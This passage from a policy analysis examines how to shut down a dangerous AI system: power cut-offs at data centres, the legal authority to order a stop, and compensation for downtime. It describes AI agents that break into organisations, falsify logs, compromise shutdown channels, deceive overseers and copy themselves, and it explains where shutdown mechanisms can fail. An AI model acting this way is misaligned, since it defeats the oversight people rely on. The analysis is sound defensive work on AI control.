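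Texas has imposed similar terms on data centres that want to draw power directly from a neighbouring power plant. *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait* (McEntush, 2026) describes a 760-megawatt campus beside a gas plant in Freestone County. As a condition of its approval, the campus must cut its power use or switch to backup power within 30 minutes of a call from ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid. One of two data centres beside a wind farm in Armstrong County must also be able to shed its entire load, which presumably means only the power it draws from the grid.

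| Rule | When it applies | Can the chips keep running on backup power? |
|---|---|---|
| Texas law, load shedding | the grid operator has to cut off customers | yes, nothing in the law forbids it |
| Texas law, emergency instruction | market services are nearly exhausted | yes, the law offers this option |
| Freestone County approval | within 30 minutes of a call from ERCOT | yes, the approval offers this option |
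| Federal orders of 2026 | shortage of power in the region | yes, this is their purpose |

All of these rules are meant to keep the grid reliable. A committee analysis of the bill published by the Texas Legislature says that large users should share in the cuts during shortages, to protect households from outages. The Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) also says the sponsors aim to manage rapid growth in demand without endangering reliability. Switching a data centre to diesel serves that purpose as well as shutting it down.

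New national standards may be more useful for stopping AI systems, if only because they would give the authorities better information. In July 2026, federal regulators ordered NERC to write binding standards for data centres and similar users, with the first due by December 31. NERC's draft would register sites with a connected load of at least 20 megawatts, enough for about 20,000 H100-equivalents. NERC has also told grid planners to collect each site's UPS settings and details of how it reconnects. Anyone designing a cut-off would need the same information, plus a full list of generators.

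### What a guaranteed cut-off would need

A guaranteed cut-off has to work even when the operator refuses to help or has lost control of the building's computers. None of the rules above requires such a cut-off. According to DW, the "kill switch" in a bill before Congress would be a set of technical steps that the AI company takes, not a physical switch.

The cut-off must reach every source of power. One approach is to put a remotely operated breaker on each source, but the Abilene campus would need at least 72 of them for its existing turbines and generators alone. If each breaker has a 1% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that all of them open is

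0.99⁷² ≈ 48%.

Two breakers in series on each source would raise this to about 99.3%, since both would have to fail for the source to stay connected. A single failure could still matter, because one 2-megawatt generator can power about 200 machines with eight H100s each, at 10 kilowatts per machine, if the site's controls switch off everything else. A model the size of Kimi K3 needs three such machines, so 200 of them could run more than 60 copies.

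The alternative is to cut the circuits between the batteries and the servers, as an emergency power-off button does. A breaker there stops the current from every source upstream, including undeclared generators. Both feeds to each server need a breaker. This is much easier with a few large UPS units than with thousands of small batteries in the racks, so a regulator might reasonably require the batteries to be outside the racks.

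Commands to cut the power should travel by a route that does not depend on the site's network. Colgan and colleagues warn that an AI system might compromise the computers that carry a shutdown order, or send its operators false readings. A dedicated cable or radio link could instead carry the order to a simple relay that no server can reach. The cut-off also needs its own meters near the racks, because a utility's meter measures only the power the site takes from the grid.

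Breakers should open if they stop receiving a signal. The emergency button that EC&M describes works by sending current to the breaker, so anyone who cuts the wire disables the button. Some breakers instead stay closed only while a small current holds them, so cutting the wire turns the site off. The drawback is that the site also turns off if a digger damages the cable.

A delay would reduce such accidents, with the same trade-off as the length of a chip licence. If the breakers wait ten minutes after losing the signal, the site stays on through a shorter fault, but software that has blocked the stop command also runs for ten more minutes. Once open, the breakers should stay open until someone resets them by hand. The controls that kept Virginia's data centres off the grid for hours also need a manual reset, although they are designed to protect the computing.

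The Indian Express (2026) notes concerns that hackers could take over a kill switch and use it themselves. Digital signatures would help block false commands, as would requiring two officials to approve each command and adding a serial number so that nobody can reuse an old one. But signatures cannot protect a breaker that opens when it stops receiving a signal, because an attacker only has to jam that signal. Using three separate links, and opening the breaker only when all three go silent, would make jamming harder. However, a hostile system could then keep the power on by faking the signal on any one link, so these signals need signatures as well.

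Finally, somebody has to test that the cut-off stops the servers. Data centre operators' routine generator tests don't show this, because they check whether the generators start. The operator could move customers' work elsewhere and cut power to one hall at a time while an inspector watches the meters. If the cut-off works at the power sources, the test could also expose hidden ones, because racks that still draw power when every declared source is off must have another source.

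### The damage a sudden cut can do

A sudden power cut erases whatever is only in the machines' working memory. A training run loses the work done since it last saved the weights. For a cluster of 10,000 chips that saves every hour, the average loss is half an hour of work, or 5,000 chip-hours, which is inconvenient but tolerable.

Losing evidence could be more serious. Colgan and colleagues imagine an AI agent that breaks into a few hundred organisations and creates so many logins for itself that nobody has a complete list. Investigators would want that list, but part of it may exist only in the machines' memory, which is erased when the power is cut. Continuously sending logs to a separate site would preserve some of this evidence, unless the agent falsifies the logs, as it does in this scenario.

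The agent in the example also runs in a colocation data centre, which rents space to many customers. Cutting power to the whole building would stop all their servers too. Some of those servers may belong to hospitals or banks, and the authorities would need to know this beforehand.

Most equipment survives a power cut, but some may not. Cooling pumps can stop while the chips are still hot, half-written files can become unreadable, and a few old disks and power supplies usually fail to restart. Turning everything back on at once also causes a surge in demand, so operators restart large sites in stages.

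A sudden power cut also disturbs the grid. Power plants adjust to a loss of demand more slowly than a breaker opens, so for a short time they produce too much electricity. Frequency and voltage rise, and large swings can damage equipment or cause further disconnections. In July 2024, the frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. The voltage reached 7% above normal, and operators had to switch off equipment that supports it. In July 2026, PJM brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes, with no significant harm to the grid.

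Cutting off a single site is therefore probably safe for the grid. Even Colossus 2 draws less than the 1,500 megawatts that dropped off the grid in the 2024 event. But the second wave in 2026 shows that one sudden loss can push neighbouring data centres onto backup power. Before that event, a PJM executive was already worried about losses of 3,000 to 5,000 megawatts. If possible, the grid operator should get a warning before the cut and again before the site reconnects.

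With a few minutes' notice, the operator could prevent much of this damage by blocking the network, copying the logs and reducing the load gradually before opening the breakers. If the AI system is actively resisting, though, it could use those minutes to act, so it may be better to cut the power immediately and lose the logs.

### Why a crude control may still be useful

The main argument for a power cut-off is that it can work when other controls have failed, because it fails for different reasons. Chip controls fail if someone smuggles chips or uses old ones without the necessary features. Software controls fail if a model evades its monitors or obtains passwords without its operators' knowledge. A power cut-off fails if someone has a hidden generator.

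Suppose software controls fail in one emergency out of five and a power cut-off fails in one out of four. If the failures are independent, both fail in only one emergency out of twenty. If they have the same causes, both could fail in as many as one out of five, in which case the cut-off would add nothing. The real rate is probably between these two. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable AI system could deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown, which would defeat both controls.

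A cut-off might also help before anyone uses it. An AI system that could escape by software alone might act immediately. If it also had to secure fuel, generators and cooperative staff, it would need longer to prepare, and people would have more chances to notice.

Supporters of energy controls concede that electricity is less concentrated than chips, since people can generate it almost anywhere, and that a developer could move abroad or split its work among several sites. They also accept that cuts could interrupt essential services, that governments could abuse the authority to order them, and that energy regulators have no expertise in judging AI systems. They say the approach works best for large sites that depend on permits and a visible power supply. It would be less effective against small systems, since a single eight-chip machine can run on a portable generator.

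## Who may order a shutdown

Even if a breaker could cut off every battery and generator at a site, someone would need the legal authority to open it. In the United States, nobody clearly has that authority. According to Colgan and colleagues, neither federal nor state officials could currently cut power both lawfully and quickly to an AI system that the government concluded had escaped its operators' control. Their study covers only American law, and mainly the sites where finished models run.

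### A different owner at almost every step

The six steps in the Brown University report run from monitoring to disconnection from the grid, and no single party controls them all.

| Step | Who has to act | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and monitoring | developer, or the firm using the model | the system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Voluntary disconnection, cancelling logins | developer, cloud provider | the system has logins that nobody knows about |
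| Shutdown of the model | developer | copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| Shutdown of the site | data centre operator | the operator refuses, doesn't answer or has lost control of its own systems |
| Forced disconnection from the network | internet carriers and exchanges, data centre operator | one missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
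| Disconnection from the grid | utility, grid operator, government | the site has backup power, or the system uses computers abroad |

Colgan and colleagues test the ladder on a moderately dangerous system. They reason that officials might quickly set legal obstacles aside if civilisation were threatened, so the law matters more in a lesser emergency.

In their scenario, an agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. A mid-sized firm licensed a leading developer's closed model, trained it further for commercial cyber operations, and now runs the resulting agent in a colocation data centre. The firm notices nothing because the agent keeps false logs. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the agent or the machines.

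The developer therefore cannot stop the agent, and the firm sees no reason to. The data centre operator could, but as far as it can tell, the agent belongs to a customer with a verified account. Disconnecting a paying customer at a stranger's request risks a lawsuit, so the operator would presumably want an official order first.

The report identifies five ways such an order could fail, including the difficulty of finding the hardware, backup power, and uncertainty about which institution has the authority to act. Joshua Joseph of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center similarly says in Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says* that somebody has to trace the harm to an AI agent, locate the hardware and whoever is responsible for it, and have a way to force the hardware off. He adds that the agent might be in a foreign data centre, where the United States has no practical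 enforcement power.

### Going to court

If the companies don't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route is through the courts, though they warn that this would take time. However, an American federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, even without hearing the other side. The applicant must present specific facts that show immediate and irreparable harm, and an order issued this way expires after at most 14 days unless the judge extends it.

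Most of the delay would probably come before the case reached a judge. In the Brown scenario, investigators would have to connect attacks on hundreds of organisations to one agent, trace it to a firm whose logs look normal, and find the building where it runs.

The applicant would also have to identify a law that someone is breaking. This may be hard because the agent is not a legal person, the firm may not know about the break-ins, and the data centre has only rented out space. A court order binds only the parties to the case and people who work with them and know about the order. An applicant who overlooks one site or internet carrier may have to seek another order while the agent moves.

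Courts sometimes stop AI systems. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) analysed 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that the system was stopped in 241 of them, including 41 in which a court stopped it. One case ended facial recognition in São Paulo's metro stations, and another overturned a debt that an Australian government algorithm had calculated. In both cases, the operator was known and the system could not be moved elsewhere during the hearing.

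### What a developer can do by itself

A developer doesn't need a judge's permission to stop a model on its own machines. OpenAI said in November 2026 that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Axios reports that the company's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would mean that software gives the order as well as carrying it out.

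But the 35 seconds start only when a person or program decides to stop the job. In July 2026, Hugging Face detected and stopped the break-in to its systems without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later, according to Perez. A fast switch would have helped only if OpenAI's monitoring had noticed the agents in time. The company says its current monitoring would have done so. The switch also would not reach the agent in the Brown scenario, which runs on another firm's hardware.

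### The directive of June 2026

The American government has forced one large AI release off the market without directly ordering a shutdown. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave a second version with fewer safeguards, Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

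The government used an export-control directive, a tool for restricting foreign access to technology. It never published the directive or stated its legal basis. Officials cited a demonstrated way to bypass Fable's safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding.

Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic then trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the method. Access returned in stages and was fully restored by July 1, which was 19 days after the directive.

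The episode shows that the government can quickly stop a commercial model that runs in one company's service, if the company obeys. It is much weaker evidence about stopping a system that has escaped, because Anthropic carried out the whole stop itself. The directive also did not affect the hardware. In the same month, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 under protest at the government's request, which rested only on voluntary agreements.

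### What AI laws already allow

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments (laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies) for three kinds of binding rule: a public power to order a stop, a private duty to carry one out, and a requirement to build in the ability to stop. Only seven contain any of these. None of the instruments in force covers the servers an AI system runs on, the chips in them or the electricity supply.

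The forty laws are not a random sample. Thirteen are American state laws on companion chatbots, which are unlikely to regulate power supplies. Perez also left out laws that regulate other activities in which people now use AI, such as the Texas law that lets the grid operator cut off data centres during shortages. Perez therefore found only that AI laws do not cover the hardware, and other laws might. Even so, the existing powers over electricity that could affect a data centre are meant for shortages, and using them against a dangerous AI system would invite a legal challenge.

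Only three of the seven binding instruments provide a way to stop a system while it is running: the EU's AI Act, an older South Korean law and Vietnam's new AI law. California's AI Transparency Act, one of the other four, requires a developer to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content.

The EU requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but only the people who oversee the system may press it. A firm that uses such a system must suspend it if the firm has reason to think the system is dangerous, a judgement left to the firm. The European Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

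South Korean law comes closer to an emergency power. The head of any central government agency may require a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the same law only lets a minister recommend that companies build the shutdown function, so an agency could demand a shutdown that the company has no means of carrying out.

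Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibilities most clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who may also require a suspension.

American law has nothing comparable. California and New York require developers to report certain incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. But neither state's law gives the office that receives the report any power to stop the model. A federal executive order of June 2026 gives AI security tasks to five senior officials without putting any of them in charge.

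### Is the law or the technology missing?

Perez's incident data appear to show that the main obstacle to a shutdown is a lack of legal authority. Nobody stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents. Legal authority was missing in 506 of those cases and the technology was missing in 126. In the remaining 340, a way to stop the system was available but nobody used it.

That result doesn't hold for autonomous systems, where the missing piece was technical in 30 cases and legal in only 5. Even these cases provide little evidence about AI agents on the internet, because only 6 of the 30 technical cases involved software agents, while 15 involved vehicles and 8 involved robots.

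The totals also depend on how the incidents were coded. Two language models from different companies classified them under rules fixed in advance, and Perez settled the disagreements about autonomous systems and physical harm. The rules counted deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, which raises the legal share considerably. Perez acknowledges this and advises caution. For the systems that matter here, the data suggest that a new legal power would often be useless without equipment that can carry out the order.

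### The American bill

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House on July 23, 2026. According to Perez, it is the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation. The bill was still before a House subcommittee on cybersecurity when Perez wrote in October.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would give the orders, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

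- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended behaviour by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

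The Secretary could then order the company to stop running the model, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or shut the system down. The company would have to preserve the weights and records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would verify compliance, inspecting the site if necessary.

A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Disobeying an order costs up to $20 million a day, about 15 times what the smallest company the bill covers would earn from the technology in a day.

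The bill applies only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from the technology, and to systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing at cloud prices. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, $100 million buys 40 million chip-hours, or roughly 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% of the rated speed. This is between the EU's threshold and California's. But as computing gets cheaper, the same sum buys more of it, so the threshold in FLOP rises, when it should fall as algorithms improve.

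These limits would leave a gap in the Brown scenario. The mid-sized firm that runs the agent would probably earn too little to fall under the bill. The agent's developer would be large enough, but has no control over the agent. The data centre would not count either, since it only rents out space. CISA could widen the definitions by rule and would have to review them every year. People who run a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial purposes would remain exempt.

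It is also unclear whether the bill covers the kind of incident its sponsors cite. Lieu told CNBC in August that Congress should pass it this year because advanced models were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were in an internal test. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as something done in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that the whole episode was "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define.

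The bill does not mention electricity, and none of the actions it lists for an emergency order targets servers or chips. CISA could consider rules on reducing the computing power a company allocates to a model, but the company would make the reduction itself. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals in general for specifying who decides to stop a system but not how to carry out the decision.

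### Proposals that reach the data centre

In May 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with support from 11 MPs and the campaign group ControlAI. It would let the Secretary of State shut down AI systems or whole data centres that pose a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The government had not endorsed the amendment.

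Data centres would have to hold regular emergency exercises and install equipment that lets them comply with a shutdown order. The government would give them as much notice as possible, and they could challenge the decision in the High Court. Before reopening, a site would have to set up monitoring and take measures to reduce the risk.

The exercises may be the most valuable part, because a cut-off needs regular testing to be reliable. Giving notice before a shutdown could undermine its purpose, since a hostile system could use the time to copy itself.

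California's legislature passed a similar rule in 2024. S.B. 1047 would have required AI developers, and in some circumstances the operators of computing clusters, to be able to carry out a full shutdown, but the governor vetoed it.

Perez proposes an emergency power under which an agency could directly order infrastructure companies to interrupt a particular AI activity when this is necessary to avert serious, imminent harm. These companies include compute providers, model hosts and the gateways that connect agents to other services. All the companies needed to stop a system would also have to agree on a plan before the system goes into use.

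| Power | Who orders | Trigger | Who must obey | Appeal | Does it reach hardware or power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 directive | Commerce Department | national security | Anthropic | none made public | no |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Secretary of Homeland Security | an incident that has already occurred | large AI companies | reconsideration, then a federal appeals court | no direct power over either |
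| UK amendment | Secretary of State | catastrophic risk | data centres and AI operators | High Court | yes, whole data centres |
| Perez's proposal | the agency that oversees the system | serious, imminent harm | compute providers, model hosts, gateways | prompt review | servers, through their operators |

A simpler legal basis might be a condition that the operator accepts before the site gets electricity. The AI Now Institute's *Infrastructure Risk* recommends that cities write such a condition into energy approvals, so that they can reduce or cut a data centre's supply in a heatwave or similar emergency. The condition is meant to protect households from power shortages, but a city or state could add dangerous AI activity as a second ground for using it. An operator that had agreed to this would find it harder to object later. The condition would not apply to existing sites until they needed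 a new approval, and it would also have to cover backup power.

### Misuse and mistakes

Critics worry that a shutdown power could do more damage than the systems it is meant to stop. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) states this view in its title. The danger would grow as more hospitals, banks and utilities depend on a few models, since one false order could disrupt them all at once.

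The American bill does little to address this. It requires CISA to consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules on shutdown capability, but an emergency order only has to be proportionate to the incident. The bill doesn't expressly require the Secretary to weigh the harm the shutdown itself might cause.

Honest mistakes are probably more likely than false orders from hackers. Suppose a serious loss of control occurs on one day in a thousand, and a warning system catches 99% of real cases but gives a false alarm on 1% of ordinary days. Over a thousand days, the system would produce about ten false alarms and one correct one, so a government that ordered a shutdown at every alarm would be wrong about ten times out of eleven.

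The bill reduces this problem by waiting until an incident has occurred, but ten people may have died by then. Perez's trigger of imminent harm would allow earlier action but lead to more mistakes. The choice between them depends largely on how much harm a mistaken shutdown does and whether anyone compensates the operator.

Political misuse is harder to guard against, because an official can call almost anything a security risk. Critics have a good example in the June directive, which the government did little to explain publicly and which took a product away from everyone, although the order was about foreigners. A future administration could use a permanent shutdown power to punish a company it dislikes or to help a competitor.

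Supporters can draw the opposite lesson from the same event, because the government had no dedicated shutdown power in June and stopped the models anyway, with a secret directive and no clear procedure for appeal. A law would at least specify who decides and on what grounds, and let a court review the decision. Lieu argues that the federal government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In Britain, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI says a country that cannot shut AI systems down in a national security emergency is not truly sovereign over AI.

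Nothing in the AI Kill Switch Act prevents the Commerce Department from issuing another export-control directive, so the government could choose between an order with a right of appeal and one without. The supporters' argument would be stronger if the Act replaced such improvised orders.

Officials may also misuse the power by refusing to use it. A lawsuit over temporary gas turbines that power Colossus 2 suggests how this could happen. In June 2026, the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, according to the trading platform Webull. The department argued that shutting down the power supply could hinder the military's use of AI, and the Defense Department, in a declaration, called the continued availability of xAI's Grok a matter of "paramount national security". The lawsuit is about pollution, not a rogue system, but if Grok did go wrong, the officials deciding whether to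 stop it would belong to a government that relies on it.

Sharing the power among many people would make it harder to abuse but slower to use. A commentator in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful* warns that concentrating the power invites abuse, but spreading it out makes it useless when it matters. Perez illustrates the second problem with an incident at a Massachusetts railway station in February 2026, when a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator and died ten days later. Passengers walked past him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the clearly marked stop button, though all of them had permission to press it.

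### Limits on the power

Most of the proposed safeguards limit what an order can do and how long it lasts. Perez would require each order to name the activity it stops, give reasons and limit the disruption to other users. It would also have to state the conditions for restarting and who may certify that the company has met them. Each order would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary. The American bill includes neither an expiry date nor conditions for restarting, so an order could last indefinitely unless the Secretary or a court lifted it.

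Lesser measures could make a mistake less harmful. Under the bill described in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the Secretary could order a slowdown instead of a shutdown. Another option suggested in the bill is moving essential services to a backup or an older version of the model. This would work for a hospital's chatbot that gives bad advice. A slowdown is less suitable for an agent that is breaking into computers, because the agent might need only a few more minutes to succeed.

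A digital signature can show that an order is genuine, but the recipient must also confirm that the sender has the authority to give it. Perez adds that the AI system should play no part in deciding whether an order is valid.

None of these safeguards establishes whether a shutdown is justified. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Lisa Klaassen (2026) call it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. Much of the evidence would come from the developer, which designs the tests, interprets the results and loses money if its model stops. Perez would therefore give regulators and independent evaluators an enforceable right to see and test the developer's evidence. They would need that access before an emergency, because by then the agent may have falsified the logs.

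## Paying for downtime

A shutdown costs both the developer and the hardware operator money. The operator loses revenue every time it stops for a false alarm. If it waits and the danger turns out to be real, most of the damage falls on other people. An operator that considers only its own finances will therefore wait for stronger evidence than the public would want.

### When an operator would choose to stop

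Suppose an operator receives a warning about a system on its machines. Let p be the chance that the warning is genuine, H the harm that a delay would then cause, and s the share of that harm the operator would bear itself, for example through lawsuits. Let D be the revenue it loses by stopping for a false alarm. A dangerous system would have to stop sooner or later anyway, so the downtime counts as a loss only if the alarm is false. The operator does better by stopping at once if

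p × s × H > (1 − p) × D.

For the public, all of the harm counts, so s drops out:

p × H > (1 − p) × D.

Suppose an unnecessary one-day stop costs $2.4 million, and delaying a necessary one causes $100 million of harm, of which the operator bears 5%. The operator would then benefit from stopping only if the warning is at least 32% likely to be genuine, while the public would want it to stop at anything above 2.3%. If one alarm in eleven is genuine, the operator would ignore them all, even though this costs the public about four times as much as stopping each time.

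Compensation changes the choice. If somebody else covers a share c of the loss from false alarms, the operator stops when

p × s × H > (1 − p) × (1 − c) × D.

In this example, c must be at least about 79% for the operator to act on the one-in-eleven warning. The operator's choice matches the public's exactly when 1 − c equals s, so an operator that bears 5% of the harm should also bear 5% of the cost of false alarms. Full compensation is too much, because the operator could then shut down at any rumour without losing anything.

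Fines instead make waiting more expensive. The AI Kill Switch Act's maximum fine of $20 million a day is about eight times what this operator would lose. However, the fine applies only after an official order, and it does not apply to a data centre that only rents out space. The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives contains no compensation for companies that obey and no protection from lawsuits by their customers. It mentions good faith only as one factor in setting a fine.

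### Who paid in June 2026

*Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as the first time a government intervention suspended general access to a model. Nobody has published a full account of the withdrawal's cost or reported any government payment. The known losses fell on Anthropic and its customers.

Anthropic's share of the cost was probably small, because its other models stayed available, as its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) left its central forecast of Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2027 unchanged at $93 billion. Claude Code, the fastest-growing product, ran on older models that the order did not affect.

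The order widened the range of bad outcomes. FutureSearch's pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's value after going public fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion when the government lifted the order. These are one forecaster's figures. Anthropic went public in November, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch had forecast.

Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), citing Forbes, reported partial refunds for subscribers who had upgraded between June 9 and 14, if they cancelled by June 20. That was more generous than the standing policy in Anthropic's *Request a refund for a paid Claude plan*, under which payments are non-refundable unless the terms of service or the law provide otherwise.

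Subscribers also got fewer included days of Fable 5 after its return than Anthropic had first offered, according to TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days*. Anthropic later extended full access to July 12. McCann (2026) reported in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* that customers who used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer than the 19 days.

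Business customers could claim little under their contracts. Anthropic's standard terms, as quoted in a legal briefing on Mondaq, let the company suspend a service that the law prohibits. They also exclude liability for any resulting losses, including lost profits.

### Possible arrangements

Nobody appears to have published a worked-out scheme to insure or compensate losses from an ordered AI shutdown. The arrangements in this table are either precedents from other fields or proposals for other kinds of AI loss.

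| Arrangement | Who pays | What triggers payment | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public compensation | taxpayers | an order that proves needless | slow, and may exclude honest mistakes |
| Business-interruption insurance | insurer | usually physical damage | an orderly shutdown damages nothing |
| Fixed-payout outage insurance | insurer | a measured outage of a certain length | a meter cannot tell why the power went off |
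| Catastrophe bond | investors | a disaster defined in advance | many shutdowns at once could exhaust it |
| Service credits | operator or developer | a broken promise of availability | contracts usually exclude government orders |
| Legal protection | customers, who cannot sue | a stop made in good faith | does not replace the operator's revenue |
| Reserve capacity | whoever keeps the spare chips | no payment, the work moves over | expensive while idle |
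| Interruptible electricity contract | other electricity customers | a call from the grid operator | the chips may keep running on generators |

### Compensation from the government

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. In *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, Musser (2026) examines whether this covers laws that force AI companies to disclose trade secrets, so the argument applies to shutdowns only by analogy.

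A regulation that destroys all of a property's economic value may automatically count as a taking. Otherwise, courts look at how much value the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and the character of the government's action. A ten-day stop removes less than 3% of a year's revenue, so the claim would be weak. Musser also notes that the government can sometimes take property in an emergency without paying. An operator therefore cannot count on the Constitution for compensation, and Congress would have to write it into the law.

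Two cases that Musser discusses suggest how a shutdown law could handle compensation. The Supreme Court accepted a pesticide law that sent companies to arbitration first, with the courts as a last resort. A federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts tobacco-ingredient law that gave companies no way to claim compensation. Like the pesticide law, a shutdown law could send claims to an arbitrator, who would check the operator's rental contracts and meter readings and award a fixed share of the lost revenue.

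A compensation scheme would also have to define which shutdown orders qualify. Paying for every false alarm, whoever was at fault, would do more to make operators cooperate than letting them sue for damages when a regulator that controls the switch uses it needlessly. Most wrong orders will probably be honest mistakes, and an operator that has to prove the order unreasonable would usually lose.

Compensation for downtime should not come from the budget of the agency that orders the shutdown. Otherwise the agency, like the operator, would have a reason to delay, since it would pay for false alarms while the public suffered the harm from delays.

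### What insurers cover

Business-interruption insurance replaces a company's income when it cannot operate. *Six Tips for Evaluating and Mitigating AI-Related Business Interruption Risk* (Palanda, 2026) reports that courts have consistently required damage to tangible property before such a policy pays. In a 2020 case, a federal court in New York held that losing the use of a property was not enough if the property was not physically altered. A data centre that is switched off with its chips intact would probably fail the same test.

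Cyber insurance is more promising, because some courts have accepted claims without physical damage. Palanda cites a 2022 decision in Minnesota that recognised coverage for business losses from a cyber incident. But a government order is not a cyberattack, so the policy would have to list such orders. Policies may not even cover the loss of an AI supplier, and the insurer Chubb advises companies to ask whether their interruption cover includes it.

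The wider insurance market is moving away from AI risks. More than 60 American insurers applied in 2026 to exclude them from standard policies, and state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) by CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS says specialist insurers do offer AI cover, but limit it to $25–50 million per customer. That would pay for ten days of downtime at a fairly large data centre, but these policies mostly cover other losses, such as lawsuits.

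Fixed-payout insurance, also called parametric insurance, pays an agreed sum when a measurable event occurs, which avoids arguments about the size of the loss. Companies such as Parametrix sell it for cloud outages. An operator that earns $100,000 an hour might buy a policy that pays $80,000 for every hour after the first twelve. For a ten-day stop, the policy would pay $18.2 million and the operator would bear the remaining $5.8 million in lost earnings.

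The same policy would cover only 40% of the loss from a one-day stop. The waiting period therefore discourages the short, cautious stops that would be most useful early in an emergency.

The policy also needs a trigger that the operator cannot set off alone, since an operator could open a breaker and claim that a government ordered it. A digitally signed order, combined with readings from meters near the racks, would be fairly good evidence of an ordered shutdown. Voluntary stops are harder to verify, but excluding them would give an operator that notices something worrying a reason to wait for an order.

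### Catastrophe bonds

Catastrophe bonds move the risk of a rare disaster from insurers to investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes a version for AI, which would work as follows:

1. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets.
2. The AI developer pays them a yearly return, and pays more if independent assessors rate its safety practices poorly.
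3. If a defined disaster occurs, some or all of the money goes towards the damage, and the investors lose it.
4. If none occurs before the bond ends, the investors get their money back.

The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want a high return because nobody knows the true risk. It estimates the developer's yearly payment as the expected loss plus four to six times that loss:

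2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%.

Five leading developers paying $10 million each could support a bond-financed fund of roughly $350–500 million. The bonds would pay for harm that AI causes, not for downtime, but a similar bond could pay out when a shutdown is ordered. That bond would also give its investors a reason to lobby against any shutdown.

AI Frontiers compares triggering payment by court decision, which is accurate but slow, with triggering it by measurement. It suggests moving the money to a neutral account when the measured event occurs and releasing it once a court has confirmed liability. An operator with wages to pay after a shutdown might need some of the money sooner.

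### What cover might cost

Here is an illustrative calculation for an operator that rents out 50,000 chips at $2 an hour each. It loses

50,000 × $2 × 24 = $2.4 million

for each day without power. If there is a 2% chance each year of a ten-day stop, the expected loss is

0.02 × 10 × $2.4 million = $480,000 a year.

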